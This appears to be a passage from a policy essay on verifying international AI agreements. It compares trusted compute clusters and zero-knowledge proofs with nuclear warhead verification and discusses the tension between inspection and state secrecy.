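The trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues describe is an information barrier for AI, and it has the same problem as information barriers for warheads. The host fears that the equipment contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector fears that it contains a hidden switch that fakes a passing result. Both sides can keep the electronics simple when they inspect warheads, but a cluster that re-runs pieces of AI training needs some of the most complicated chips in the world.

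Some information barriers compare each warhead with a stored measurement of a reference warhead, so the inspector first has to be sure that the reference warhead was genuine. Kimpson's corrupted recordings raise a version of the same problem.

Physicists have also looked for ways to avoid recording the secret. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes that the host load a set of detectors in advance with the reverse of the pattern a real warhead should make. When neutrons pass through a real warhead into the detectors, the two patterns cancel out and leave a uniform image, from which the inspector learns only that the warhead is real. A fake leaves a visible mark. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead, so the host can't prepare a set to match a fake.

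Cryptographers have similar methods for computation, called zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that someone followed a given procedure without revealing the data. These proofs take far more computing than the original computation, and Ansari puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms.

### Transparency against security

In *Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, the researcher Mark Daley summarises how the political scientists Coe and Vaynman explain why governments so rarely agree to arms control. A government needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the government could exploit in a later crisis or war. The conflict is worst when satellites are not enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side, a description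 that closely fits AI data centres.

Vaynman and Volpe's two variables help to explain how severely inspection conflicts with secrecy. Distinguishability, or how easily observers can tell military from civilian use, affects how closely inspectors have to look. Integration with civilian industry affects how much else they see. The jobs in an AI data centre are hard to tell apart and belong to many different users, so inspectors would have to look closely and would see a lot besides what they came to check.

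According to Daley, a monitor checking a declared training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Even a series of simple compliance reports could show how often a company runs experiments and how reliable its machines are. A rival can also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI.

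He therefore proposes a design requirement he calls filterability. Inspectors should be able to get the answer about compliance separately from all other information, and the host should be able to verify what they collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but calls it a conjecture that similar results would hold against a government.

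Optimists think technology can largely remove the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that governments could verify some agreements even with existing hardware.

Privacy-preserving methods answer part of the objection. If a trusted cluster works as intended, inspectors can test a model, the most valuable thing they could steal, without being able to copy it. The cluster doesn't hide the facts that Daley worries about, such as the number of chips and the timing of the work, because inspectors need many of those facts to do their job. A zero-knowledge proof can limit what one exchange reveals, but it can't stop a rival from learning more by combining the result with satellite pictures and job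 advertisements.

The methods also depend on equipment that neither side yet has reason to trust, as China's 2025 complaints about Nvidia's chips showed. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access. That would help if an agreement were needed soon, but it would also expose more secrets, worsening the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

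Daley expects the two pressures to reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, and the fear of spying grows. His example is the long debate over nuclear test bans. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real but difficult, and opponents of a ban assumed it would work well while supporters stressed the difficulty. The two sides of an AI agreement could disagree in the same way about any untested method of disguising a training run.

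Better tests would narrow that argument. Speed also matters. Daley notes that a system gives no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied. Continuous sensors detect a run sooner than monthly inspections of chip logs, but they also give a rival a continuous stream of information.

In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States also announced a channel for AI incidents, which lets one side warn the other about an accident but doesn't let either check what the other is training. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also wants national AI institutes to develop the technical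 skills together.

Before any agreement existed, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for detecting nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles of development and testing, perhaps beginning with unofficial or separate national exercises. Some of this work would reveal little. Kimpson's experiment, for example, used one chip, a clamp-on probe and a small model, and he has published the data, so laboratories in both countries could repeat it without showing each other anything secret.
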